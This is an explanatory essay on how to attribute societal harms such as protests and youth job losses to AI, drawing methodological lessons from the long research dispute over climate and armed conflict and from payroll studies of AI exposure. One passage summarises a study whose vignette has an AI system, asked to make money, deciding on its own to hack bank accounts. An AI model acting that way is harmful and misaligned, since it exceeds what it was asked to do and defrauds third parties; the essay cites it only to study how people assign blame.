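# Attributing societal harms to AI when many causes interact: what the dispute over climate and conflict teaches

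## What it means to say AI caused a societal harm

A societal harm is one that appears across a population rather than in one person, such as fewer jobs, more violent protests, or pupils who reason less well than pupils did ten years ago. Journalists, campaigners and researchers now blame artificial intelligence (AI) for harms of this kind. Some of that blame may be fair, but many other causes affected jobs, protests and schooling before AI arrived. Those causes still operate and often influence one another. Working out what AI contributed is a problem of causal attribution, which means tracing an outcome back to its causes.

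The French student protests of autumn 2026 prompted some typical claims about their causes. The protests began in the Paris region in mid-September and spread across the country, and some ended in clashes with police, according to Euronews' *From blockades to violence* (2026). Mark (2026), in *AI is starting to hit young workers, and the backlash could spread*, a post on an investment blog, granted that the protests were officially about education but tied them to a broader anger and to AI's effect on the young. Bouchardon (2026), in *France's students in revolt*, listed more causes: zero growth, rising unemployment, soaring fuel prices, an austerity budget, crumbling schools and too few teachers.

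In the United States, anger about AI focused on data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) cites a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against data-center development. *AI Provokes Popular Rebellion* (Bello, 2026) treats anger over data centers, jobs and water as one worldwide uprising.

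### Rate, path and share

Someone who says that AI caused a societal harm could be answering any of three questions: whether AI makes that kind of harm more common than it would otherwise be, how it does so, and how much of a particular harm, such as one wave of protests or layoffs, is due to AI. A good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered.

Researchers can know how much an exposure raises the rate of a harm without knowing how it does so. In 1854 the physician John Snow showed that Londoners whose water came from the Southwark and Vauxhall Company died of cholera at 14 times the rate of those who bought from the Lambeth Company. Robert Koch isolated the bacterium 30 years later, and more than a century passed before anyone worked out how its toxin acts. Snow's comparison was still enough to justify closing the pump, according to *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic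 Evidence*.

The opposite case is more common in arguments about AI, where someone describes a plausible path to harm but doesn't show that AI changed the rate of harm. For example, an argument might go that employers use AI instead of hiring beginners, so young people lose hope and protest. Every step is believable, but there may still be no more protests than there would have been without AI. Adding more paths does not fix this. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how AI could make conflicts outside the great-power rivalry more dangerous, traces several paths one at a time. That method understates the total effect wherever two paths reinforce each other, and it risks counting the same effect twice wherever two paths share a driver, such as the spread of AI capability.

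Share is the hardest to establish, and Dawid and Musio (2021) use a lawsuit to explain why in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual cases. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg and left it open for 80 mg. In the two test cases, it found no proof that the drug was responsible. Dawid and Musio point out that the individual question is odd because everybody already knows that the woman took the drug and has diabetes, so only the relation between the two is left to discover.

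The same gap exists in medicine. A trial can provide evidence about whether aspirin will help Ann's headache, but whether aspirin relieved her headache yesterday is a different question, as the example in *The Probability of Causation* (2017) shows. Similarly, diet can be a cause of high blood pressure in a population without being the cause in a given patient. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) builds its definitions on this distinction.

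For a trend in a whole society the tools are thinner still. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, takes up the claim that social media explains much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012, which is probably the closest existing parallel to claims about AI. Felton knows of no formal method for attributing a population trend of this sort to its causes. Methods do exist for single events, such as a death or the outbreak of a war, but one of the main ones assumes that the cause never helps anybody. That is a very strong assumption for social media, and surely no weaker for AI, which costs some people work and brings work to others. Felton's advice is to assess such claims informally for now, partly by ruling out rival explanations. (One number that people do quote is the attributable fraction, the share of a harm that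 would disappear if one cause went away and the others stayed.)

### The vocabulary, in one cup of coffee

Suppose Maria drinks a coffee at nine in the evening and then sleeps for six hours. Did the coffee cost her any sleep? The answer depends on the counterfactual: how long the same Maria would have slept on the same night without it. Say seven hours. The total effect of the coffee is the difference it makes through all paths together, here one hour lost. In the usual notation $Y(1)$ is her sleep with coffee and $Y(0)$ her sleep without it, and the effect is

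$$Y(1) - Y(0) = 6 - 7 = -1.$$

Nobody ever gets to see both numbers for the same night, so researchers compare averages over many nights or many people.

Averages can mislead, though. Maria drinks late coffee mostly when she has a deadline, and deadlines keep her awake even without coffee. The deadline is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can make them move together. Maria would tend to sleep worse on coffee nights even if the coffee were decaffeinated. In Dawid and Musio's medical example, a doctor who reserves one treatment for sicker patients will make that treatment look worse than it is. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments by chance. If Maria tossed a coin each evening to decide about the coffee, deadlines could no longer influence the choice, and the comparison would be fair.

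The coffee disrupts Maria's sleep partly through caffeine and partly by making her get up at night to use the bathroom. Caffeine and the bathroom trip are mediators, intermediate steps through which a cause acts. Her flatmate drinks espresso after dinner every day and still sleeps well. Habit is a moderator here, a condition that makes an effect stronger or weaker.

Confounders and mediators are easy to mix up. Researchers want to hold confounders constant, but if they hold a mediator constant, say by comparing only nights on which Maria got up equally often, they remove part of the effect they set out to measure. In a study of AI and protest, unemployment could be either. It is a confounder if it was already high in a town and affected how employers there took up AI, and a mediator if AI raised it. Researchers can tell which by checking whether unemployment rose before or after employers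 took up AI.

People's judgments about what caused a harm do not very closely follow their views of what would have happened otherwise. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had 50 people read a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. In another version, the user orders the hacking, and readers rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82. Yet in that second version, readers' estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the user did not differ reliably from their estimates without the AI. The ratings shifted with who had chosen to hack. A bank fraud story is very different from a wave of protests, but the result gives some reason to suspect that people will over-blame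 a technology they think of as acting on its own.

### How to write down a testable claim

Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that every quantitative study must be able to state its estimand, the exact quantity it aims to estimate, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. *Theoretical and empirical estimands*, which applies their advice to foreign aid, defines an estimand by a hypothetical intervention, a quantity for each unit (such as a person or country) and a target population. Medical researchers have a stricter version. The 2025 TARGET guideline, described in *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, is a 21-item checklist for studies that use existing data to imitate a trial nobody ran. Among other things, researchers must specify who is eligible, which treatments they compare, when follow-up starts and ends, and what counts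 as the outcome.

For a claim about AI, most of the work comes down to five decisions.

1. Which harm? "Unrest" could cover a blockaded school, a riot and a vote against a building permit, and the last of these is just local politics. The claim needs something that a researcher can count in the same way before and after AI arrived.

2. In whom? French pupils aged 15 to 18 and American homeowners near a building site may both be angry, for unrelated reasons.

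3. Over what period? Most trials of quitting social media last one to three weeks, Felton notes, while the claim that they are supposed to test concerns years of use. Gradual change brings a further problem, because nobody knows in advance when its effects should start to show.

4. Which AI? It might be people's use of AI tools, or employers' expectations of what AI will soon do, or AI-made text and video, or the spending on data centers. A company can freeze hiring because of what it expects from AI without using any.

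5. Compared with what? The alternative could be a world with no AI, a world with slower adoption, or a world in which some other technology did the same job.

Medical researchers have already debated the fourth decision. Hernán and Taubman object to statements such as "100,000 deaths a year are attributable to obesity". People can lose weight by exercise or by liposuction, and the effect on mortality may differ, so the number means little until someone specifies the intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which quotes them, argues that this is too strict because it would stop epidemiologists from studying states like obesity as causes at all. Felton takes a middle position, that a loosely defined treatment still has an average effect across its versions, weighted by how common each one is. That seems right, but it works less well for AI than for obesity, because the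 mix of versions changes so fast that an average from 2024 may describe a mix that no longer exists.

The fifth decision, which world to compare against, is harder for AI than for climate. Researchers who attribute extreme weather to climate change compare the odds of a heatwave or flood under observed conditions with the odds in a pre-industrial world without human-caused warming, as *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) explains. They agree on that baseline even when they disagree about how to model it. Researchers have no agreed baseline for AI. Without chatbots, for example, some employers would have sent the same work abroad or bought other software.

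The comparison also has a scale. Felton imagines a badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. If one of them quits, that person goes on breathing everybody else's smoke; if they all quit, the air clears. Write $Y_i$ for the health of resident $i$. The effect of a local intervention is

$$Y_i(\text{only } i \text{ quits}) - Y_i(\text{nobody quits}),$$

and the effect of a global one is

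$$Y_i(\text{everybody quits}) - Y_i(\text{nobody quits}),$$

with both averaged over all residents. An experiment that takes AI tools away from a few hundred students or office workers measures something like the local effect. Those people still compete with colleagues who use AI, and they still read what AI wrote. Besides, taking a tool away from somebody who has leaned on it for two years is different from never having handed it over. So a small result in such an experiment is weak evidence against a large effect on society. (It is weak evidence for one, too.)

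### "AI is causing unrest", rewritten

Here are three claims that someone could actually test, with the five decisions filled in.

| | Data-center claim | Hiring claim | Fear claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Protests of more than 100 people | Share of high schools that pupils blockaded | Stated willingness to join a protest |
| In whom | US counties | French *départements* | Working-age adults in one country |
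| Period | The year after a developer announces a project | September and October 2026 | The day of a survey |
| Which AI | Spending on AI | Employers' use of AI in entry-level jobs | News that employers expect AI to replace staff |
| Compared with | Similar counties where a developer announced a warehouse or factory | Slower adoption | News of equal job losses from another cause |

Cameron describes data centers as a proxy for wider worries about the cost of living, which is why the data-center claim includes a warehouse. If people protest just as much against a warehouse that strains the local grid, they object to the strain, and AI is incidental.

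Poverty is an obvious confounder for the hiring claim. Bouchardon reports that the French movement began in high schools in the poorer towns around Paris, and poverty could explain both bad schools and a weak market for first jobs. The claim would be seriously weakened if, among equally poor *départements*, blockades were as common where employers had barely used AI as where they had used it widely. Most high-school pupils are also not yet looking for full-time work, so AI hiring decisions would have to affect them through their families or through their expectations about their own future.

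That makes the fear claim worth testing separately. Economists at Goldman Sachs, whom Cameron cites, say that an AI-driven wave of layoffs has yet to materialize, while Cameron reports that fear for jobs already feeds opposition to AI. If AI is stirring people up over work now, fear looks like a more likely path than actual job loss. Researchers can test the fear claim by randomly assigning people to read different news items, which deals with confounders. The weakness is that surveys record whether people say they would march, and many who say so stay at home. Even if all three claims were true, they wouldn't settle the share question for France, because none of them establishes how many of that autumn's blockades would have happened anyway.

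### Why climate and conflict

Researchers have already had a similar argument over whether a changing climate leads to more armed conflict. Climate, like AI, is a diffuse cause that reaches nearly everybody, and it acts through harvests, prices, migration and much else. Wars, like protests and layoffs, have many causes at once. The politics were urgent, so people wanted an answer before there was enough evidence. Researchers disagreed over method for two decades, which makes the dispute useful to anyone who now has to judge claims about AI. *Revealing the Excitation Causality between Climate and Political Violence* (2022) describes broad expert agreement on a strong association, but modeling results that are "divergent or even contradictory". The match with AI is imperfect. For example, companies may well consider local politics when choosing a site for a data center, whereas local politics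 does not affect where droughts occur.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison before, so it has not yet faced criticism. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, draws lessons for AI regulation from research on why students drop out of university. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, compare AI with climate change, but their subject is who should bear responsibility. Felton is closest in method, and names widespread access to generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) as another society-wide change that trials on whole groups could help to study.

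## How researchers came to disagree about climate and conflict

In 2009 Marshall Burke, Edward Miguel and three colleagues published *Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa*. They studied sub-Saharan countries from 1981 to 2002 and found that years in which a civil war killed more than 1,000 people in battle were more common when a country was hotter than usual. They then combined this result with climate models to project roughly 54% more armed conflict by 2030, or 393,000 extra battle deaths if future wars are as deadly as recent ones, as quoted in the blog post *Climate change and civil war* (Blattman 2009). The projection, unlike the historical finding, assumes that African countries will go on reacting to heat as they did in the 1980s and 1990s.

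A year later, Halvard Buhaug of the Peace Research Institute Oslo re-ran the analysis in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars* (Buhaug, 2010), using many model specifications and other measures of drought, heat and civil war. He concluded that climate variability predicts armed conflict poorly, and that political exclusion, weak economies and the end of the Cold War explain the wars better. *Sensitivity Analysis of Climate Variability and Civil War* (Buhaug, Hegre and Strand, 2010) extended the tests to the outbreak, incidence and severity of wars and again found no link. Buhaug, Hegre and Strand also noted that the 2009 paper found no effect of rainfall, although Miguel and two co-authors had reported in 2004 that poor rainfall raised the risk of civil war by slowing economic growth. The 2004 study used rainfall as an instrument, a method that a later section explains.

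Buhaug had four main objections, according to *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* (2015). The sample left out violence in the Sahel. The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths a year was too strict. The two decades studied happened to combine warming with frequent war, whereas after 2000 temperatures kept rising and wars became rarer. Finally, the model compared each country only with itself. That last choice and the choice of control variables produced most of the disagreement.

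### Comparing a place with itself

Nigeria is hotter than Norway and has had more civil conflict, but the two countries also differ in history, wealth, institutions and a great deal that nobody has measured. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, use this pair to explain why they ignore such comparisons altogether. They compare Nigeria only with Nigeria, and look for more conflict in the years that were hot by Nigerian standards. Their model is

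$$\text{conflict}_{it} = \beta \,\text{climate}_{it} + \mu_i + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

for place $i$ in year $t$, with $\varepsilon_{it}$ for everything left over. The constant $\mu_i$, which economists call a fixed effect, absorbs whatever stays the same about a place, such as its geography or colonial past. The constant $\theta_t$ absorbs whatever hits every place in the same year, such as a slump in world prices. What remains in $\beta$ is how much conflict changes when a place departs from its own normal climate. Some studies replace $\theta_t$ with a trend line, as Burke and Miguel's team did in 2009. Temperature and conflict were both rising in Africa over their period, and any two rising series will look related.

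Buhaug dropped the country constants from his main models. Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010), in *Climate and Civil War*, replied that dropping them only tests whether a result survives more confounding. Hotter countries are on average much poorer and less democratic, with less schooling and worse health, and without the constants all of these differences affect the estimate for heat.

Burke's side had the stronger argument, at least for learning what heat does. But the constants have a drawback, which they acknowledged. A model that discards every difference between countries can hardly show whether consistently democratic countries fight less. Buhaug wanted to know why African civil wars happen, and those differences may be much of the answer. So climate can be a poor predictor of war even if heat raises the risk of war. Hsiang and colleagues give crime as an example. The number of police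 on the street may matter a lot for crime in New York City on a given day, even though population explains far more of the difference in crime between New York City and North Dakota.

Researchers studying AI can use only part of this design. In Nigeria a cool year may well follow a hot one, so researchers can repeatedly compare hot and cool years in the same country. Employers who adopt AI seldom stop using it, so a town's years without AI generally come before its years with AI. This makes the effects of AI hard to separate from those of anything else that changed in the meantime.

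### Controlling for a consequence of the cause

In another set of models, Buhaug controlled for the previous year's income per head. Poor countries have more wars, which is a reason to control for income, but heat also lowers income, so the control could remove part of any effect heat has on war.

Suppose a hot year ruins the harvest and cuts incomes by 4%. Suppose every 1% of lost income adds half a percentage point to the chance of civil war, because people with little to earn at home give up less by joining a rebellion. And suppose heat does nothing else. Then a hot year raises the chance of war by two percentage points. A researcher who controls for income, though, compares hot years with cool years in which income was the same, and finds no difference at all. In symbols, with $T$ for temperature, $I$ for income and $C$ for conflict,

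$$I = cT + u, \qquad C = aT + bI + v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else that moves income and conflict. The total effect of temperature is $a + bc$. The model with income in it returns only $a$, which in this example is zero. In the more likely case, where heat also acts in other ways, the control hides part of the effect.

The same control can also create a new bias. If a country stayed prosperous through a very hot year, something probably held up its economy, perhaps a competent government. Competent governments also tend to prevent wars. So at any given level of income, the hot years come disproportionately from well-governed countries, which makes heat look less dangerous than it is. Hsiang and colleagues work through a similar case and note that the bias can run in either direction.

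Income is hard to handle because it is a confounder between countries but a mediator within one country over time. Hot countries tend to be poor for reasons that go well beyond their climate, so a researcher who drops the country constants needs to control for income. One who keeps them doesn't need that control, and adding it makes the estimate worse. Using last year's income doesn't help much, as Burke and colleagues point out, because investors who see a war coming pull out before it starts.

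They also put Buhaug's preferred climate data into their own model. The link got stronger. One extra degree Celsius now added more than 10% to the risk of war, about double their original estimate. (These must be percentage points of yearly risk. A relative increase of about 5% per degree could never have led to a projection of 54% by 2030.)

In other checks, the link to temperature was weaker when they counted every conflict with at least 25 battle deaths. When they extended the data to 2008, the link for 2003 to 2008 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Income per head had grown about six times as fast in those years as in the previous two decades, and democracy had spread, though they did not claim to know which change mattered. In a published letter, *Climate robustly linked to African civil war*, Burke, Miguel and colleagues (2010) agreed with Buhaug that the link was weaker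 after 2002. This considerably weakens the projection for 2030, which assumed that conflict would remain as sensitive to heat as before.

The exchange resumed in 2014, when Hsiang and Meng (2014), in *Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa*, re-examined both papers. They objected that Buhaug had omitted tests or used incorrect ones, both in choosing a model and in comparing his results with those from 2009. When they tested whether a model could safely leave out the country constants, the data strongly rejected leaving them out, according to Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2014), in *Climate and Conflict*. The comparison of results matters for reading any failed replication, because a new estimate can be statistically insignificant without contradicting the original. For example, if the original estimate is 5 and the new one is 2, with a plausible range from −3 to 7, the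 new estimate is not significant because the range includes 0, but the range also includes 5. Hsiang and Meng concluded that nothing in Buhaug's paper rejects the 2009 result. This doesn't show that the 2009 result is right, and Hsiang was by then a regular co-author of Burke and Miguel.

Buhaug replied with a letter titled *Concealing agreements over climate-conflict results*. O'Loughlin, Linke and Witmer (2014) defended the claim in their title, *Modeling and Data Choices Sway Conclusions about Climate-Conflict Links*. By then, that claim was hard to dispute.

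### Pooling the studies

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel had meanwhile tried to get beyond one contested dataset by pooling everything that met their standard. Their 2013 paper covers 60 studies of 45 datasets, on subjects from horn-honking drivers to the collapse of empires. They admitted a study only if it followed the same place over time, or if they could reanalyze its data that way. To make the results comparable, they expressed each one as the percentage change in conflict for a shift of one standard deviation (σ) in the local climate, roughly the size of an ordinary good or bad year for that place. Then they averaged, giving precise studies more weight:

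$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_j w_j \hat\beta_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{s_j^2},$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimate from study $j$ and $s_j$ its standard error.

Conflict between groups, such as riots and civil wars, rose by 11.1% for each standard deviation (σ) of change in climate, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Violence between individuals rose by 2.3%. For temperature alone, conflict between groups rose by 13.2%, and all 27 modern estimates of temperature's effect were positive. The researchers expected most inhabited places to warm by 2 to 4σ by 2050, so they warned of a large increase in human conflict.

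Others drew very different conclusions from much the same literature. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its 2014 chapter on human security, found no "strong positive relationship between warming and armed conflict". *One effect to rule them all* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014), a paper with 26 authors, attributed the difference to the pooling of results from different studies.

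*One effect to rule them all* argued that the pooled studies overlapped. Nineteen of the 22 modern studies of group conflict included African countries, so the average looked more precise than it was. The paper also argued that it made little sense to combine such different studies. Its supplement points out that pooling treats the effect of drought on cattle prices and violence in present-day Somalia as comparable to the effect of decades of cold on war in medieval Europe. Finally, the paper objected to how results were chosen. The pool represented the link between national rainfall and civil war by the 2004 paper alone, although later work, some of it by the same authors, had failed to confirm that link. It also usually included only one climate measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect. The critics found 12 omitted measures, all with effects below the published average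 and none statistically significant.

They then re-ran the pooled analysis with three changes, separately and together.

| Version of the 2013 analysis | Median effect per σ | Range covering 95% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11.0% | −2.7% to 27.3% |
| Civil conflict only | 9.7% | −5.9% to 30.5% |
| Previous year's climate only | −0.1% | −12.3% to 22.9% |
| Omitted climate measures added | 7.6% | −5.2% to 20.8% |
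| All three changes | 3.5% | −13.1% to 23.4% |

The switch to the previous year's climate is the change that matters, because it eliminates the effect by itself. Buhaug and colleagues made it because most of the data are annual, so for a war that breaks out in February, that year's average temperature mostly describes weather after the fighting began. But a drought that sets off riots within weeks would not show up in their version. When they used same-year climate throughout, the median was 7.4%.

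In *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) conceded none of the criticisms. They wrote that they had already tested for overlap between studies, and that the average stayed significant even if every pair of studies was correlated at 0.7. Their statistical model also allowed effects to differ between settings. To test whether the choice of studies mattered, they added imaginary missing studies, each a copy of the least favorable real one. Adding twenty lowered the average only to 8.2%, and it took more than 80 to make it insignificant. This is a good answer to the charge that they had overlooked unfavorable papers, but it doesn't really address the complaint that they took the wrong number from the papers they did include.

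They also accused the critics of outright mistakes. A line of code searched for a variable name with the wrong capitalization, and so dropped a large temperature effect. They called the omission of two further studies inexplicable, although the supplement explains that Buhaug's team didn't have the data to calculate lagged effects for them.

The other main error they alleged concerns the ranges in the table. Imagine 100 people whose ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. Their average age is about 50, give or take six years. To say that the average might be 4 or 96, because some of the people are that old, would be a blunder, and Hsiang and colleagues say that Buhaug's team made it. They are right about the average. The wide range still answers a question that a reader may care about more, which is what to expect in a country or a type of conflict that nobody has studied. There the effect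 could plausibly be nothing, or could even go the other way. (Their own 2013 paper puts about 10% of the distribution for group conflict below zero.)

After fixing the mistakes but keeping the critics' choice of studies, Hsiang and colleagues got an average effect of 3.9% for the previous year's climate. Adding the current and previous year's effects gave 4.1%, or 11.2% for temperature alone. They present this as agreement with their original finding, but the effect for all climate variables together, though still positive, is well under half of 11.1%. They also report P < 0.01 for a lagged temperature effect of 5.97 with an uncertainty of 2.97, which looks too generous. If that uncertainty is a standard error, as it seems to be elsewhere in their reply, P is closer to 0.05.

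### What a larger literature did to the estimates

The timing problem did lead to better practice. In *Climate and Conflict*, the working-paper version of a review published in 2015, Burke and colleagues added last year's climate to the model:

$$\text{conflict}_{it} = \beta_0\,\text{climate}_{it} + \beta_1\,\text{climate}_{i,t-1} + \mu_i + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Adding climate's effect on conflict in the same year ($\beta_0$) to its effect in the following year ($\beta_1$) shows whether climate adds conflict or only changes its timing. If a hot year merely brings forward a war that was coming anyway, the following year has correspondingly less war and the two effects sum to zero. If a failed harvest keeps hurting people into the next year, the two effects have the same sign. A meta-analysis of 55 studies estimated that a 1σ rise in temperature increased group conflict by 11.3% and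 violence between individuals by 2.4% in the same year. For rainfall, the two-year sum for group conflict was 3.5%.

The number of studies then roughly doubled in a decade. The 2024 update, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, confirms that extreme climate is associated with more violence but puts the average effects lower than before. Miguel presented the numbers in a World Bank talk, using slides by Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025). The median effect of a 1σ rise in temperature was about 5% across 47 studies of group conflict, about 2% across 27 studies of crime and other violence between individuals, and 1 to 2% across nine studies of self-harm. The slides describe the magnitudes as smaller "by roughly 1/2". On the published figures, that is true for group conflict, where the estimate fell from 11.3% to about 5%, but the estimate for violence between individuals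 has barely changed.

The 5% is also closer to the critics' 3.5% than to the original 11.1%, although the critics' figure covers rainfall as well as heat. Early estimates in a new field often shrink, partly because striking results are published first (discussed in a later section). Real differences between places may also contribute. In Africa, the effect of heat on conflict is far smaller in countries with higher incomes, according to the slides, and safety nets seem to weaken it elsewhere.

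The assessments have moved closer together too. By 2022 the IPCC had medium confidence that climate variability and extremes are associated with more conflict. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* (2024), a review of causal pathways, describes early research on rainfall as deeply divided and finds a growing consensus that drought raises the risk of several kinds of conflict. It doesn't rank climate among the most important drivers, and it finds the link only under certain conditions, such as dependence on farming, a lack of irrigation, or discrimination against an ethnic group. *The nexus of climate and conflict in the Lake Chad Region*, a review from October 2025, reports a similar shift in work on that region, from fairly deterministic accounts before 2012 to explanations that involve many causes.

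One disagreement has survived as a question of which kinds of conflict climate affects. According to the 2024 review, drought contributes more to communal violence and riots than to full-scale civil wars. Burke and colleagues found in 2010 that temperature mattered mainly for the large wars. The two results concern different climate variables, so both could hold, but they make it hard to speak of a single effect of "climate" on "conflict".

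### Asking the people who disagreed

None of the pooled figures measures how much of the world's conflict is due to climate. At a workshop in March 2018, Katharine Mach of Stanford University presented a different approach, the structured questioning of experts. The aim, according to *Bridging Research and Policy on Climate Change and Conflict*, was to learn how far scientists agree on the causal links, the size of the effect under various conditions, and the uncertainty.

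For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach and colleagues questioned eleven experts, including Burke and Buhaug. The experts agreed that climate has affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%. They ranked low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence well above climate, and they considered climate's influence the most uncertain of those they ranked.

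These estimates are judgments that climate "influenced" between 3% and 20% of wars. That is a looser claim than an attributable fraction, which would mean that those wars would not have happened in a steadier climate. Still, two researchers who had spent years disputing each other's regressions could both accept that climate matters and that other things matter more. Part of their dispute had always been about which of those two points to emphasize.

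### Settled and unsettled

Most researchers now accept that short-run climate shocks, such as a hot year or a drought, raise the risk of conflict on average. The size of the effect varies widely by place, and the best current estimate for group conflict is an increase of around 5% for each standard deviation of change in climate.

The effect of long-run climate change is much less certain, because the method that made the short-run results credible works badly over long periods. Burke and colleagues explain the problem in *Climate and Conflict*. Write $Y_t$ for the amount of conflict in a society at time $t$ and $C_t$ for its climate. The quantity of interest is what the same society would do under a different climate,

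$$E[Y_t \mid C_{t+\Delta t}] - E[Y_t \mid C_t],$$

but researchers can observe only what a later society does under a later climate,

$$E[Y_{t+\Delta t} \mid C_{t+\Delta t}] - E[Y_t \mid C_t].$$

If $\Delta t$ is one year, the society has hardly changed and the two expressions nearly match. If it is a century, the comparison is between two different societies. People may adapt to slow warming by changing crops or moving, which would make the short-run figures too high for projections. But in the 2025 slides, estimates covering longer periods and more lags tend to be larger, so adaptation can't be assumed. This problem is milder for AI, which has spread over years rather than a century, though AI itself changes quickly in that time.

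Attributing a single war to climate is even harder, because an average effect doesn't show what caused any one war. Burke and colleagues compare climate to rain on a road. Crashes are more common in the rain, but nearly every one involves a driver's mistake or a mechanical fault. To argue that drought helped to start the war in Syria, for example, a researcher has to trace what happened there.

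## Testing whether AI has reduced employment

The effects of AI are harder to isolate than the effects of weather, because firms choose whether to use AI. A firm that buys AI tools may be growing fast, or losing money and looking for savings. Either way, it would probably have hired differently from its competitors even without AI. By contrast, nobody in Nigeria decides how hot a year will be, so the country's hot and cool years should differ, on average, only in the weather and its consequences.

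Comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't give mixed answers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower hiring of junior staff in adopting firms, while Baird and colleagues linked the adoption of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more entry-level hiring of software engineers. Meng and Chen (2026), who cite both studies in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the evidence doesn't fit a universal story of AI replacing workers. But firms that are already expanding their software teams are also likely to buy Copilot, so the second result may reflect which firms buy the tool more than how it affects hiring.

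AI also reached rich economies at about the same time. People in most of them could use ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022, so none of these countries can serve as a comparison without AI. A firm that avoids AI can't either. It competes for customers and staff with firms that use AI, so AI can still affect how many people it employs.

### Comparing occupations instead

Most researchers therefore compare occupations. They give each one an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of its work AI could do or is used for. Then they check whether employment in high-scoring occupations has fallen relative to the others since a chosen date, usually the launch of ChatGPT. The most common score, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, starts from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time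 it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation can score high on this measure even if nobody in it uses AI or has lost a job. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an alternative based on what people ask Claude to do.

Write $E_0$ and $E_1$ for employment in exposed occupations before and after the date, and $O_0$ and $O_1$ for employment in the others. The estimate is

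$$(E_1 - E_0) - (O_1 - O_0).$$

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It equals the effect of AI on exposed jobs only if employment in both groups would have changed equally without AI and AI did not affect the other jobs.

The second condition fails easily. Suppose there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 others, and AI leads five people to move from the first group to the second. Exposed employment falls to 95, other employment rises to 105, and the estimate is a loss of ten jobs, even though everybody is still working. The method also can't detect a loss that hits all occupations equally. So it doesn't measure AI's total effect on employment, although people often quote its results as if it did.

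Most exposure scores never change, which is a problem because exposure itself changes over time. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored each of 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and found that exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From late 2023, about half of the decline came from firms shifting their hiring towards less exposed jobs, and about 40% came from firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. If a bank rewrites its junior analyst role to include more time with clients and less time drafting reports, AI may have changed the job a lot, but a study that counts analysts will find no effect.

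### The payroll evidence

The best-known finding comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Their regression controlled for each firm's overall changes in employment from month to month, so a firm that was shrinking across the board couldn't produce the result by itself.

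In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and put the gap at 19%. The new figure doesn't need a regression. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% from November 2022, and employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19.$$

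The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap grew. On the newer measure, the gap grew by about four points in a year, from 15% in the data to July 2025 to 19%. The older kind of estimate still points the same way, but it became more sensitive to the exact model after the team improved its method of assigning workers to occupations, which is difficult because about 30% of job titles are missing.

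The gap is also much larger than any overall loss. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 2%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, and the team reports no sign of economy-wide displacement.

Some details do suggest that AI played a part. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, so the losses there mostly affected beginners. The losses are also greatest where people use Claude to do a task for them. For the youngest workers, an increase of one standard deviation in that kind of use goes with about 10% lower employment, while use that complements the worker shows no such link. A slump caused by interest rates wouldn't obviously follow that pattern. The decline is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, although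 those may simply be the states with the most technology jobs.

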